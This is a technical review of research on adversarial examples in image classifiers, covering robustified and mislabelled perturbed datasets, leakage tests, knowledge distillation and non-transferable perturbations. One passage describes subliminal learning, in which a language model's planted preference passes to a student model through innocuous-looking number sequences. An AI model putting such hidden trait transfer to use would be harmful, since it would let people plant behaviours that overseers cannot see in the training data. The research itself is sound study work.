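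*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) points out that Tsilivis and colleagues trained without data augmentation, the usual practice of randomly altering training images, such as by shifting or flipping them. Ilyas and colleagues used it for this set. Li and colleagues report that the choice of augmentation can make a large difference. A classifier trained on their own robustified set, which they built from an ℓ2-robust network, kept 18.93% accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 0.5, close to the 21.85% in the table. The robustness seems real in at least some training setups, but it is small and easily lost.

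*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* reports a replication in which the robust accuracy of the classifier trained on robustified images fell from 42.2% at an ℓ∞ budget of 3/255 to 2.0% at 8/255. Over the same range, the robust accuracy of the adversarially trained network used to make those images fell from 83.2% to 61.6%.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, who ran this replication, attribute the gap to non-robust features that remain in the robustified images. To test this, they rebuilt the dataset a second time using the activations of the classifier trained on those images. If that classifier had learned only robust features, the new images should have resembled the class on their label, but they mostly resembled their starting images, as the control images do. Crawford and colleagues conclude that robust features are partly made up of useful non-robust ones. A robust network may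 respond to the whole combination, while a network with standard training on the same images can pick out the non-robust parts.

The robustified set therefore doesn't isolate robust features cleanly. It is mainly useful as a comparison, because changing only the images, with the training method held fixed, changed how robust the classifier was. Engstrom and colleagues use this result to argue that vulnerability isn't entirely due to a standard component of training, such as gradient descent or a particular architecture. The AutoAttack results weaken the argument, because the classifier resisted attack on only a fifth of test images.

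### Perturbed images with the target's label

The other two datasets test the more surprising claim, that a classifier can learn to recognise ordinary photographs from non-robust features alone. For both, Ilyas and colleagues trained a standard ResNet-50 and then altered each training image x, with correct label y:

1. Choose a target class t.
2. Run 100 steps of targeted PGD on the standard network, so that it assigns x to class t. The ℓ2 budget is 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for Restricted ImageNet.
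3. Save the perturbed image with the label t.

A budget of 0.5 spread evenly over 3,072 values changes each one by about 0.009, or a little over two of the 256 brightness levels, so a person sees an ordinary photograph with the wrong label.

The two datasets differ in how they assign t. In the random-target set, each image gets a class drawn at random from all the classes. In CIFAR-10, the images labelled "deer" then show all ten kinds of object in roughly equal numbers, so the visible object doesn't predict the label. In the fixed-target set, t is the class that follows the image's original class in the list, and the last class wraps around to the first. Every cat gets the label "deer", every deer "dog", and every dog "frog".

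Ilyas and colleagues then trained new networks on these images and tested them on unperturbed photographs with their correct labels.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Most of the training images labelled "cat" showed other things, with a small perturbation towards "cat" added, yet the new network often recognised real cats in unperturbed photographs. According to Ilyas and colleagues, the perturbations contain patterns that also occur naturally in photographs of cats, and the new network learned to use those patterns.

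The Restricted ImageNet scores need a different baseline because the dataset's classes are very uneven in size. Dog breeds make up 118 of its 203 ImageNet categories. If the test images follow those proportions, a classifier that always predicts "dog" scores 58%, not far below 64.4%. But the fixed-target labels don't train a network to do this, since most of the training images are labelled as the class that follows "dog". A network that always predicted that class would be right at most about 10% of the time.

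The results are also evidence against the idea that the perturbations exploit only chance patterns in the training images, because a network that had learned only such patterns would do no better than guessing on new photographs. Ilyas and colleagues also tested the networks on CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set for the same ten classes. The random-target network scored 55% and the fixed-target network 44%. Crawford and colleagues replicated the experiment on CIFAR-10 and got 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones.

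The scores don't measure how much of a normal classifier's accuracy comes from non-robust features. A perturbation contains only patterns that affect the first network, and PGD may use only some of those. The new network is also trained on perturbed images but tested on unperturbed ones, which can lower its accuracy even if the patterns are highly predictive.

### Why fixed targets are the stronger test

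With random targets, a small amount of a robust feature can be enough for good results on the test images. Engstrom and colleagues give the example of a single feature that is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and that an attacker can change by at most 0.1. The feature is robust, since a change of 0.1 can't reverse its sign.

Let t be +1 when the new label is "cat" and −1 when it is "dog". Because the new labels are random, t times the feature averages zero before the attack. The attack moves the feature by 0.1 towards the new label in every image, which raises the average to 0.1. A linear classifier trained with the simple loss from the weighted-vote model will therefore give the feature a positive weight. The sign of the feature matches only half the labels in the perturbed training set, but it classifies every unperturbed test image correctly, so a small shift in a robust feature is enough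 to produce perfect test accuracy without any non-robust feature.

Fixed targets prevent this. With two classes, every cat gets the label "dog" and every dog gets the label "cat", so the average is −1 before the attack, and the attack can raise it only to −0.9. A classifier that used the feature would learn to associate it with the wrong class and get every ordinary test image wrong.

In the fixed-target version of CIFAR-10, a network can therefore learn two rules. It can choose the label from the visible object, so that anything that looks like a cat is a "deer", or it can name the class whose fragile patterns are present. The first rule is enough to fit the training labels, but it mislabels every ordinary test image, and only the second labels them correctly.

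Ilyas and colleagues tested which rule the network had learned by comparing its predictions on the original images with the correct labels and with labels shifted by one class. It matched the correct labels on 43.7% of images, the shifted labels on 16.2%, and neither on the remaining 40% or so. The network therefore followed the fragile patterns more often than the visible objects, although the visible objects reliably predicted the training labels.

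They then made another fixed-target set with perturbations computed on an adversarially trained network. A perturbation of this size rarely changes such a network's prediction, so it should add few fragile patterns. The visible objects and the new labels were the same as before. This time, the network trained on the set matched the correct labels on 5.8% of images and the shifted labels on 65.5%, so the source of the perturbations determined which rule it mostly learned.

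### Goh's leakage test

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured how much a classifier could learn from robust features in the two sets. Goh trained a robust linear classifier on the original CIFAR-10 images and used its ten weighted sums of pixels, one per class, as features. These features are linear, so Goh could calculate exactly how much an attacker could change their values. Goh required each feature to stay useful for at least one class under ℓ2 perturbations of up to 0.25, and required the classifier to keep the same answer within that distance on at least 80% of test images.

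Goh then trained a new linear classifier on each perturbed dataset, using only these ten features. On ordinary test images, the classifier trained on the random-target set had 23.5% accuracy, and the one trained on the fixed-target set had 6.81%. Guessing would give 10%. The 23.5% score is well above that, so some robust information had leaked into the random-target set. The 6.81% score is below it, as expected if the robust features pointed to the wrong classes.

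Goh describes these scores as 23.5% "out of 88%" and 6.81% "out of 44%". The 44% is correct, because Ilyas and colleagues report 43.7% for fixed targets on CIFAR-10. But the 88% appears to be their Restricted ImageNet score for random targets, which was 87.9%. The matching CIFAR-10 score is 63.3%, so the ten features reached 37% of the deep network's accuracy, not 27%. Neither percentage is a true share of the accuracy, since guessing alone would give 10% and different features can supply the same information.

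Goh calls the result a weak lower bound, because features from a robust deep network might reveal more leakage. The result could also be an overestimate, because Goh required the features to be robust at a distance of only 0.25, while the perturbations in the dataset were up to 0.5 long. Some of the 23.5% may therefore come from features that Ilyas and colleagues would count as non-robust.

Engstrom and colleagues accept that leakage is a valid concern and say it was one of their main reasons for making the fixed-target set. They still think the random-target set shows that PGD changes features in the data and that networks can learn from images that look mislabelled to people. They rely on the fixed-target set for the claim that non-robust features are enough to classify ordinary images. Goh agrees that this set provides stronger evidence and that non-robust features plausibly account for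 most of its result.

### Other explanations of the fixed-target result

Ruling out leakage leaves open the possibility that the attack exploited only a meaningless direction, to which the first network gave weight by mistake. Engstrom and colleagues argue that the second network would then have learned to depend on that direction too and done badly on real photographs. Since it did fairly well, they conclude that the perturbations follow directions that matter for ordinary images.

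*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) explains how the second network could succeed without such directions. It treats real images as lying on a thin sheet in the space of all possible images. With two classes, cats and guacamole, the first network's decision boundary runs close to the sheet, a distance ε below each cat and ε above each guacamole. The attack moves each cat down by 2ε and labels it "guacamole", and moves each guacamole up by 2ε and labels it "cat".

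A second network trained on these images also puts its boundary at a distance ε from them. The perturbed cats are labeled "guacamole" and lie 2ε below the sheet, so the new boundary passes ε above them, which is still ε below the sheet. An unperturbed cat lies on the sheet, above the boundary, so the second network correctly classifies it as a cat. Yet distance from the sheet can't predict a real image's class, because it is zero for every real image.

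This explanation depends on the second boundary staying very close to the images. Every training image in the region where the cats were is labeled "guacamole", so a network could fit those labels by classifying the whole region as "guacamole". It would then misclassify every ordinary cat. The dimpled manifold model therefore needs a separate explanation of why training puts the boundary just above the perturbed images instead of further away.

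*Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) argues for a third explanation, that the perturbations contain features of the target class that people can recognise, and that the new network learns from those. This fits the random-target set easily. But in the fixed-target set, the images labelled "deer" would contain a faint deer pattern on top of a clearly visible cat, while the clearly visible deer would all be labelled "dog". The network would have to learn the faint pattern and ignore the clearly visible animal. Goh's score of 6.81% shows that ten simple robust features don't make this possible, but it doesn't rule out more complex ones.

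The fixed-target experiment establishes that perturbations made by a standard attack on a standard network contain enough information about their target classes for another network to learn to classify new photographs. The source of that information is less clear. Because the first network computed every perturbation, the second may be learning from the first network's outputs, as in knowledge distillation, and not directly from patterns in the photographs. The experiment also does not show that all adversarial perturbations contain such information, and Nakkiran built a set of perturbed images from which a new network learned almost nothing useful. All these tests train networks on labelled images, and Li and colleagues found non-robust features far less useful for networks that learn without labels.

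### Medical images

CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet contain everyday photographs. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues applied the random-target method to five datasets from MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images for testing classifiers. They trained a convolutional network, WRN-16-8, from scratch on images of 32 by 32 pixels.

For each dataset, they first trained a standard network. They took the training images that it classified correctly, perturbed each one towards a random class with 100 steps of PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, and relabelled it as that class. They then trained a new network, the "non-robust-only" model, on these images. They also trained a robust model on the original images, using a form of adversarial training that combines the ordinary loss with a penalty for predictions that change under attack.

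All the scores are balanced accuracies, which average the accuracy on each class, so always choosing the most common class gives no advantage. The non-robust-only model scored well above chance on all five datasets. On PathMNIST, which contains microscope images of tissue, it scored 59.24%, compared with 11% for guessing. On PneumoniaMNIST, a set of chest X-rays with two classes, it scored 81.62%, compared with 50% for guessing.

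The standard models, which could use all features, had the highest accuracy on ordinary test images in all five datasets, and the robust models came second. Adversarial training lowered accuracy by about 2 to 12 percentage points, depending on the dataset. On PathMNIST, the standard model scored 88.55% and the robust model 76.08%. On OctMNIST, a set of retinal scans, the scores were 82.90% and 72.60%.

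Mouton and colleagues attribute this loss to the robust models' weaker use of non-robust features. Adversarial training has other effects too, such as making the training images harder to fit, so the loss isn't a clean measure of how much those features contribute. The robust models kept most of their accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255:

| Dataset | Type of image | Robust model, clean | Robust model, AutoAttack |
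|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | Tissue under a microscope | 76.08% | 57.45% |
| PneumoniaMNIST | Chest X-ray | 83.68% | 73.85% |
| OctMNIST | Retinal scan | 72.60% | 59.00% |
| OrganSMNIST | CT slice | 73.71% | 67.88% |
| BreastMNIST | Ultrasound | 74.75% | 64.79% |

Under the same attack, no standard or non-robust-only model scored above 0.04%.

The study also tested the models under distribution shift, where the test images differ systematically from the training images. It used the original test images after changes such as blurring, added noise, altered contrast and JPEG compression, which were not designed to fool any particular network. The standard model's accuracy fell to 24.89% on PathMNIST and 27.72% on OctMNIST, while the robust model scored 45.78% and 60.90%. Robust models did better than standard ones on every dataset except PneumoniaMNIST. The models trained only on non-robust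 features generally lost accuracy as the standard models did, and most ended up only slightly above chance.

Patterns that an attacker can reverse therefore seem to be easy to damage by accident too, at least in these images. The evidence comes from artificial changes to the images, not from images taken at new hospitals or with new scanners. Mouton and colleagues also note that training the standard models on altered images, which they didn't do, might have narrowed the gap. They tested only one type of network, on small two-dimensional images. Doubling the budget to 8/255 changed individual scores but not the overall pattern.

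The larger weakness is that the study used only random targets, so leaked robust features could account for some of the non-robust-only scores. The PneumoniaMNIST results give some reason to suspect this. The non-robust-only model came within about two points of the robust model on ordinary images, and it was the only one of the five to do well under distribution shift. Leaked robust features could produce both results. Because PneumoniaMNIST has only two classes, a fixed-target version would be simple to make by perturbing every image towards the other class and swapping the labels.

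## The knowledge-distillation argument

Ilyas and colleagues perturbed images towards new classes and gave each one the label that their trained network would then choose. Wallace (2019) argues in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* that these labels leak information about the trained network into the dataset. On this account, a new network can learn from the dataset because it is imitating the first one, which is known as knowledge distillation.

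### How distillation works

Distillation trains a new network, the student, on the outputs of a trained network, the teacher. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean used it in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) to transfer what a large model had learned to a smaller one. The teacher classifies a collection of inputs called the transfer set, and the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities, or "soft targets".

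The probabilities of the wrong classes are informative too. If the teacher gives a photograph of a cat a higher probability of being a dog than of being a truck, the student learns something about how the classes are related. But these probabilities are often close to zero, so Hinton and colleagues divide the teacher's scores by a temperature T before applying the softmax. Suppose the scores are 8 for "cat", 4 for "dog" and 0 for "truck". At T = 1 the probabilities are 98.2%, 1.8% and 0.03%. At T = 4 they are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%, which makes the differences between the wrong classes much easier to learn.

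The student uses the same temperature T during training. If the correct labels are available, its loss can be a weighted average of two cross-entropies, one for the soft targets and one for the correct labels. The gradients from the soft targets shrink in proportion to 1/T², so Hinton and colleagues multiply that part of the loss by T² to keep the relative contributions of the two parts roughly the same when T changes.

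The transfer set doesn't have to contain every class. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025) describes an experiment by Hinton's group in which a student trained on the teacher's scores for images of every digit except 3 still learned to recognise 3s.

In the datasets of Ilyas and colleagues, the student trains on a single label for each image, without probabilities. Wallace counts this as an indirect form of distillation because the label is still the teacher's prediction.

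### Learning from a network's mistakes

Wallace's main experiment used no perturbations. Wallace trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for two epochs (passes through the training images). The network reached 63.1% test accuracy and misclassified 18,768 of the 50,000 training images. Wallace kept only those images, labelled each with the network's wrong answer, and trained a new ResNet-18 on them for 50 epochs from fresh random weights. The new network scored 49.7% on the original test set, although every label in its training set was wrong.

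This is possible because a network's mistakes are not random. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that a moderately accurate network might associate green backgrounds with frogs, and so label a horse on grass as a frog. A student network trained on that image with that label can learn the same association, which helps it recognise real frogs.

But a green background is a robust feature, since a small perturbation can't remove it. The experiment shows that a student can learn from wrong labels alone, but not whether it learned from fragile patterns or from large, visible ones.

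In another experiment, Wallace trained a small convolutional network to 99.1% accuracy on the handwritten digits of MNIST, then used it to label the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST. The labels, such as "8" for a dress, make no sense to a person. A new student network trained only on these labelled images scored 91.04% on the MNIST test digits. Accuracy rose to 94.5% when Wallace first rescaled the clothing images using the mean and variance of MNIST.

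Wallace also ran a small two-dimensional experiment, this time with adversarial perturbations. A small network first learned random labels for 32 random points in the unit square. Wallace then moved the points by up to 0.12 in each coordinate so that the network misclassified them, and trained a second network on the moved points, labeled with the first network's wrong answers. The second network classified 23 of the 32 original points correctly. Random guessing would do at least as well about 1% of the time.

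The labels in this problem were random, so the data contained no pattern for classifying new points. The second network could only have recovered part of the first one's decision boundary, including labels that the first network had memorised. A single run on 32 points is weak evidence about image classifiers, but it shows that a network can copy a teacher without learning anything true about a class.

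Wallace concludes that training on mislabelled adversarial images is a special case of learning from a trained network's errors. In the experiments without perturbations, however, the labels came from the teacher network. Ilyas and colleagues chose their labels at random or by a fixed rule, so any information about the teacher must be in the perturbations.

### A linear teacher and student

A linear classifier shows how a perturbation can carry this information. Let the teacher answer with the sign of w·x, and let the images x be independent of one another, with an average of zero. For each image, toss a coin to choose the label t, which is +1 or −1. Under an ℓ2 budget of ε, the perturbation that moves the teacher's score furthest towards t is ε·t·w/‖w‖, so the perturbed image is

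x′ = x + ε·t·w/‖w‖

Suppose the student's weights are the average of t·x′ over N images. (A student that starts with zero weights and takes one gradient step on the simple weighted-vote loss gets weights in this direction.) Because t² = 1, the average is

ε·w/‖w‖ + (1/N) Σ tᵢxᵢ

The first term is the teacher's direction, which is the same in every image. The second is noise, because the random labels make the images cancel each other out.

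If an image's 3,072 pixel values vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.25, its typical length is √3,072 × 0.25 ≈ 13.9, so a perturbation of length 0.5 is relatively small. But averaging over 50,000 images reduces the noise to 13.9/√50,000 ≈ 0.06 and leaves the signal from the perturbation at 0.5. The cosine of the angle between the student's weights and w is 0.5/√(0.5² + 0.06²) ≈ 0.99, so the student has copied the teacher almost exactly. With only 1,000 images, the noise is about 0.44 and the cosine falls to about 0.75.

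This calculation doesn't depend on whether w is useful. Suppose the means of the two real classes lie 0.5 on either side of zero along some direction u, with a standard deviation of 0.25. A teacher whose weights point along u classifies 97.7% of ordinary images correctly, and its student does almost as well. A teacher whose weights are perpendicular to u scores 50%. Its student copies it just as closely and also scores 50%. The student's accuracy on ordinary test images is therefore evidence that the copied direction predicts the class, but its success in copying the teacher is not.

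High test accuracy still doesn't show that the predictive part of the feature is fragile. Goh's contaminated feature, u + 5v, combines a robust, useful direction u with a fragile, useless direction v. An attack with ε = 0.5 moves an image by 0.10 along u and 0.49 along v. With random labels, the averaging student recovers u and v in the right proportions, so its score has the same usefulness as the teacher's, 0.58. All of that usefulness comes from u, and the attack hardly moved the image in that direction.

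Fixed targets are harder for a linear student because the visible classes no longer cancel. In the earlier problem with two Gaussian classes, the class means were ±(1, 0.2), the standard deviations were 1 and 0.1, and the most accurate classifier had weights (1, 20). If we use that classifier as the teacher, perturb every input towards the other class with ε = 0.5, and swap the labels, the inputs labelled +1 have a mean of about (−0.98, 0.30). Only the second coordinate, the fragile one, has the right sign for that label.

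A student that averages t·x′ has weights (−0.98, 0.30) and classifies only 17% of ordinary inputs correctly. The most accurate classifier for the perturbed data divides each coordinate's mean by its variance, which gives weights of (−0.98, 29.9), and classifies 94% of ordinary inputs correctly. Both students receive the same leaked information, but only the second weights it heavily enough to overcome the visible classes.

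In the linear case, every image gets the same perturbation, apart from its sign. The closest equivalent for a deep network is a universal perturbation, a single pattern that changes the network's answers on many images. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) repeats the random-target experiment with universal perturbations instead of ones computed for each image. Networks trained on the resulting images learned something useful about ordinary images, but apparently less than networks trained with standard perturbations. Some of the useful information in a deep network's perturbations therefore seems to depend on how they vary from image to image.

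### Why perturbations contain training images

The linear example takes the teacher's weights as given. Two papers by the same three researchers explain where the perturbation's direction comes from in networks with one hidden layer. In outline, each step of gradient descent changes a hidden unit's weights by a weighted sum of training images. The gradient with respect to the input is a weighted sum of the hidden units' weights, so an attacker who follows it adds a weighted sum of training images to the input.

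Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, make this exact under strong assumptions. There are two classes, only the hidden layer learns, and training continues indefinitely in infinitely small steps. The training images must also be nearly orthogonal, which means that the inner product of any two of them is close to zero. An earlier theorem by Frei and colleagues then gives the network a linear decision boundary. Its answer for an input z is the sign of

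Σ λₙ·yₙ·(xₙ·z)

where xₙ is a training image, yₙ is its label (+1 or −1), and λₙ is a positive weight. The worst perturbation points along Σ λₙyₙxₙ, or exactly the other way, depending on the target class. In other words, it adds the training images of the target class and subtracts those of the other class. Nearly orthogonal images don't cancel, so information about all of them survives in the sum.

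Kumano and colleagues then derive the boundary of a student trained on the perturbed images. As in the linear example, it has one term from the mislabelled images and one from the perturbations, which is ε times a rescaled copy of the teacher's function. With random labels, the first term mostly cancels. For a test input that is weakly correlated with all the training images, the first term grows no faster than d/N, where d is the number of pixel values and N the number of images, while the second grows like d/√N. With enough images, the student therefore assigns the same label as the teacher, except to inputs that closely resemble a few training images and have little in common with the rest.

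The argument also covers perturbations added to random noise instead of photographs. With enough dimensions and enough noise inputs, the student agrees with the teacher on any given input with high probability, and it can classify all the teacher's training images without having seen any of them.

Kumano and colleagues tested the idea on deeper networks than the theory covers. They used a six-layer convolutional network for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and a WideResNet for CIFAR-10. The table gives the students' accuracy on ordinary test images after training on ℓ2 perturbations.

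| Dataset | Photographs or digits, random targets | Photographs or digits, fixed targets | Noise, random targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.9% | 38.4% | 27.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 54.8% | 25.1% | 30.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 77.1% | 42.8% | 10.2% |

When the perturbations changed only a few pixels, the CIFAR-10 student still reached 54.9% accuracy with random targets, but only 16.8% with fixed ones. Students trained on perturbed noise beat guessing on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST but not on CIFAR-10. Kumano and colleagues suggest that noise may differ too much from photographs for the student to learn patterns that work on both.

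The experiments with artificial data show more clearly what leaks from teacher to student. The teacher trained on random noise with random labels, which contained nothing that could help classify new inputs. The students trained on fresh noise with perturbations added. With 10,000 dimensions and 10,000 noise inputs, a student reproduced 99% of the random labels in the teacher's training data, compared with 50% when the same noise had no perturbations. In 100 dimensions, the student trained with perturbations reproduced only 63%.

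Kumano and colleagues say their theory supports the view that perturbations contain class features. But in this experiment the features were arbitrary labels that the teacher had memorised, much as in Wallace's two-dimensional problem. The theory explains why perturbations carry information about the training set, but whether that information helps with new images depends on the data. Kumano and colleagues also say they don't consider whether the features are robust.

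The first theory can't apply directly to the usual image datasets. Its orthogonality condition requires at least as many dimensions (d) as training images (N), but CIFAR-10 has 3,072 dimensions and 50,000 training images. The condition also limits ε to the order of √(d/N), which shrinks as the number of images grows. Ignoring constant factors, this limit is about 0.25 for CIFAR-10, half the ε that Ilyas and colleagues used.

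In *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (2024), Kumano and colleagues remove these restrictions. The theory covers any distribution of images, any budget and any training time, and it uses a standard one-step gradient attack. In exchange, the hidden layer must be very wide. In such a network each weight moves only slightly during training, so nearly every hidden unit that was active for an input at the start is still active at the end. For the simplest loss, the perturbation of an image x is parallel to

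(T/N) Σ yₖ·Φ(x, xₖ)·xₖ + ξ

where T is the training time and ξ is a remainder left over from the random starting weights. If the hidden units are of the common type that outputs zero whenever its input is negative, Φ(x, xₖ) is the probability that a randomly initialised unit is active for both x and xₖ. This probability is higher for similar images, so each perturbation draws most heavily on the training images that resemble x. Its direction therefore varies from image to image, unlike in the first paper. The sum can grow in proportion to T√d, while the remainder stays roughly constant, so longer training and larger images bring the perturbation closer to the sum.

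The student is likely to agree with the teacher on an input if approximate versions of their two boundaries put the input on the same side and the input is far enough from both. Higher dimension consistently helps to meet the distance conditions, while larger perturbations, more images and longer training help only up to a point.

For the simplest loss, the required width grows with d² and with the square of the total training time. For CIFAR-10, d² is about 9.4 million, although a width of about 100 was enough in experiments on high-dimensional Gaussian data. Kumano and colleagues also point out that their theory covers only low-level features, the training images themselves. Deep networks can combine pixels into more abstract patterns, and the theory doesn't describe how perturbations might encode those.

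### Features or weights

Engstrom and colleagues reply to Wallace that "distillation" could mean either that a student ends up with weights like the teacher's or that it learns to use the same features. They rule out the first meaning because their datasets also work for students with a different architecture, whose weights have no counterpart in the teacher. The second, they say, is what they had proposed. They also describe ordinary training as distilling features from the people who labelled the images.

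Research on subliminal learning has since provided a clear example of distillation that depends on the weights. Cloud and colleagues prompted a language model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. After they trained a copy of the original model on the numbers, it named owls as its favourite animal more often. The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. For example, numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher influenced a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a Qwen2.5 student. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did influence each other, probably because their training had started from the same saved model.

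Cloud and colleagues also prove that when teacher and student start from the same initial weights, one small enough gradient step on the teacher's outputs never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the inputs.

The same thing happens in small image classifiers. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) gave an MNIST network three extra outputs that were not included in its training loss. They then trained a student, which started from the same initial weights as the first network, to match only those three outputs on images of random noise. The student correctly classified an average of 55.28% of real digits over 100 runs.

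The gradient for matching the extra outputs was almost perpendicular to the gradient for classifying digits, with an average cosine of 0.0075. But the small overlap persisted over many steps, and when Kitkana and Arora removed it, accuracy fell to 10.14%, about chance.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar setup with and without shared initial weights. The student scored 75.16% when it started from the teacher's initial weights and 9.52% when it started from different ones. The initial weights determine how the extra outputs depend on the hidden layer, so matching those outputs moves the student's hidden layer in a helpful direction only if both networks started with the same weights.

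The explanation may differ for language models. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect in openly available models disappeared when they retrained all the weights instead of a small add-on. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes an explanation for language models but reports that it doesn't explain the MNIST case.

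Subliminal learning can't explain the experiments of Wallace or of Ilyas and colleagues, because Wallace's students started from new random weights and some of those trained by Ilyas and colleagues had a different architecture from the teacher. The students could still learn because they trained on class labels, which mean the same thing in every network. This supports Engstrom and colleagues' reply that their students learned the teacher's features, not its weights.

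Engstrom and colleagues also doubt that a teacher's answers are generally enough to reconstruct it. They accept that a modest number of labelled points can determine a linear classifier, but a deep network is so flexible that it can fit any labelling of its training set, so many different networks agree with the teacher on the same points. They cite a failed attempt by Milli and colleagues to reconstruct a ResNet-18 from its answers on random noise. The CIFAR-10 student that Kumano and colleagues trained on perturbed noise also failed, doing no better than guessing.

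But the student doesn't have to match the teacher everywhere. Wallace's digit classifier scored over 90% after training only on clothing, because it agreed with its teacher closely enough on digits. Deep networks are flexible enough that a student may fail to recover the teacher's behaviour, but it won't necessarily fail. Engstrom and colleagues have more direct evidence against the distillation argument in Nakkiran's set of perturbed images. The labels match the teacher's answers, yet a new network trained on the set learned almost nothing useful.

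### What divides the two sides

Wallace agrees with Engstrom and colleagues on most of what happens in these experiments. The teacher learns from correctly labelled photographs, its perturbations carry some of what it learned, and the student recovers part of that. If the teacher had learned nothing that applies to new photographs, the student would have nothing useful to recover. Distillation therefore describes how the information reaches the student, which is compatible with the claim that the information consists of useful features.

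The disagreement is about how much the student's success proves. Wallace's experiments show that a student can learn from a teacher's wrong answers without perturbations, and that this need not involve fragile patterns. Good test accuracy after training on mislabelled images is therefore not evidence for non-robust features by itself. This weakens the evidence from the random-target experiment in particular, because the contaminated linear feature produces the same result even though all its predictive information is in a robust direction.

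The fixed-target experiment is harder to explain by distillation alone. The student can fit those labels either by imitating the teacher or by naming the class that follows the visible object, and distillation does not explain why it would learn to imitate the teacher when the other rule is simpler. As in the Gaussian example, the student must give the fragile patterns more weight than the visible ones. Ilyas and colleagues' claim that networks readily use such patterns explains why it does, although the evidence still comes from patterns that a trained network selected.

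## Perturbations without useful features, and why others transfer

Engstrom and colleagues frame the 2019 debate around two accounts of how an attack works. In the "bugs" account, a classifier puts a large weight on a direction unrelated to the class of ordinary images, and the attacker moves the image along it. In the "features" account, the attacker reverses a pattern that helps the classifier label new images.

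If all perturbations were bugs, training with less overfitting might remove them. There would also be no particular reason for one network's bugs to fool another network, or to teach a new network anything about real photographs. Features should do both, because a pattern that predicts "cat" in new images is useful to other networks that learn to recognise cats.

Nakkiran argues that some adversarial perturbations contain useful features and others are only bugs. Experiments by Ilyas and colleagues had shown that standard attacks produce the first kind, so Nakkiran set out to build the second.

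### Perturbations that fool only one network

The gradient towards a target class probably mixes the two kinds. Photographs of planes usually have a blue background, so the gradient that turns "dog" into "plane" may make the image bluer, which would influence many networks. The same gradient also changes the image in ways that affect only the network under attack. PGD follows the whole gradient, so it makes both kinds of change.

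To avoid the shared part, Nakkiran trained ten more ResNet-18 networks, f₁ to f₁₀, from different random starting weights. The attack on the original network f then minimises

L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y)

where t is the target class and y the correct one. The first term moves f's answer to t, and the second keeps the other ten networks' answers at y.

A linear example shows why this works. Suppose each network's score for the target class is w·x, with w = s + p, where s is the same in every network and p is private to each. Both have length 1, and p is perpendicular to s and to the other networks' private parts. A perturbation of length ε along w raises the attacked network's score by 1.41ε and a new network's score by 0.71ε, so it partly transfers. A perturbation of the same length along p alone raises the attacked network's score by ε and leaves the new network's score unchanged.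 Averaging over ten networks leaves s intact while the private parts mostly average out, so the attacker can use the ensemble's gradient to find the direction to avoid.

Nakkiran tested the method on CIFAR-10 with budgets of 8/255 (ℓ∞) and 2.5 (ℓ2), and counted how often a freshly trained ResNet-18 also chose the target class. Nakkiran then rebuilt the fixed-target set and trained a new network on it. Each image in this set is perturbed towards the next class and labelled as that class. The last two columns give the new network's accuracy on ordinary test images, first with the correct labels and then with labels shifted by one class.

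| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Transfers to a new network | Correct labels | Shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran, ℓ∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran, ℓ2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Private perturbations therefore exist for almost every image, and they fool the attacked network nearly as reliably as ordinary ones. Networks trained on them scored far below the 10% expected from guessing because they learned to predict the class that follows the visible object's class in the label order.

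The fixed-target scores don't prove that the private perturbations contained nothing useful, since the network might have ignored a weak pattern because the visible object was easier to learn. Crawford and colleagues ruled out this explanation by repeating the experiment with random targets. The new network scored 11.3%, about the same as guessing, compared with 62.0% for ordinary perturbations.

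This result is weaker evidence against the distillation argument than Engstrom and colleagues suggest. A student could copy p perfectly and still do no better than guessing on ordinary images, as with any linear teacher whose weights don't predict the class.

In their reply to Nakkiran, Engstrom and colleagues argue that ordinary perturbations must contain more than a slight trace of useful features, because their fixed-target network's predictions matched the fragile patterns more often than the visible objects. Nakkiran's results for ordinary PGD weaken this argument. Under ℓ2, predictions matched the fragile patterns only slightly more often (33.2% to 27.3%), and under ℓ∞ they matched the visible objects more often. Nakkiran used a different network, an ℓ2 budget five times as large and 10 attack steps instead of 100, so the result seems to depend on how the perturbations are made.

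### Vulnerability from noisy labels

Nakkiran also built a dataset to show that a network can become vulnerable even when the data contain no fragile pattern. Each image is the size of a CIFAR-10 photograph and is either all white (every pixel value is +1) or all black (−1). Every value has random noise of up to 0.1, and 10% of the labels are wrong.

A classifier that adds up the pixel values and takes the sign always gets the colour right, even under ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.9, because no pixel value can change sign. The pixel noise is independent of the colour, so directions that leave the total brightness unchanged contain no information about the label.

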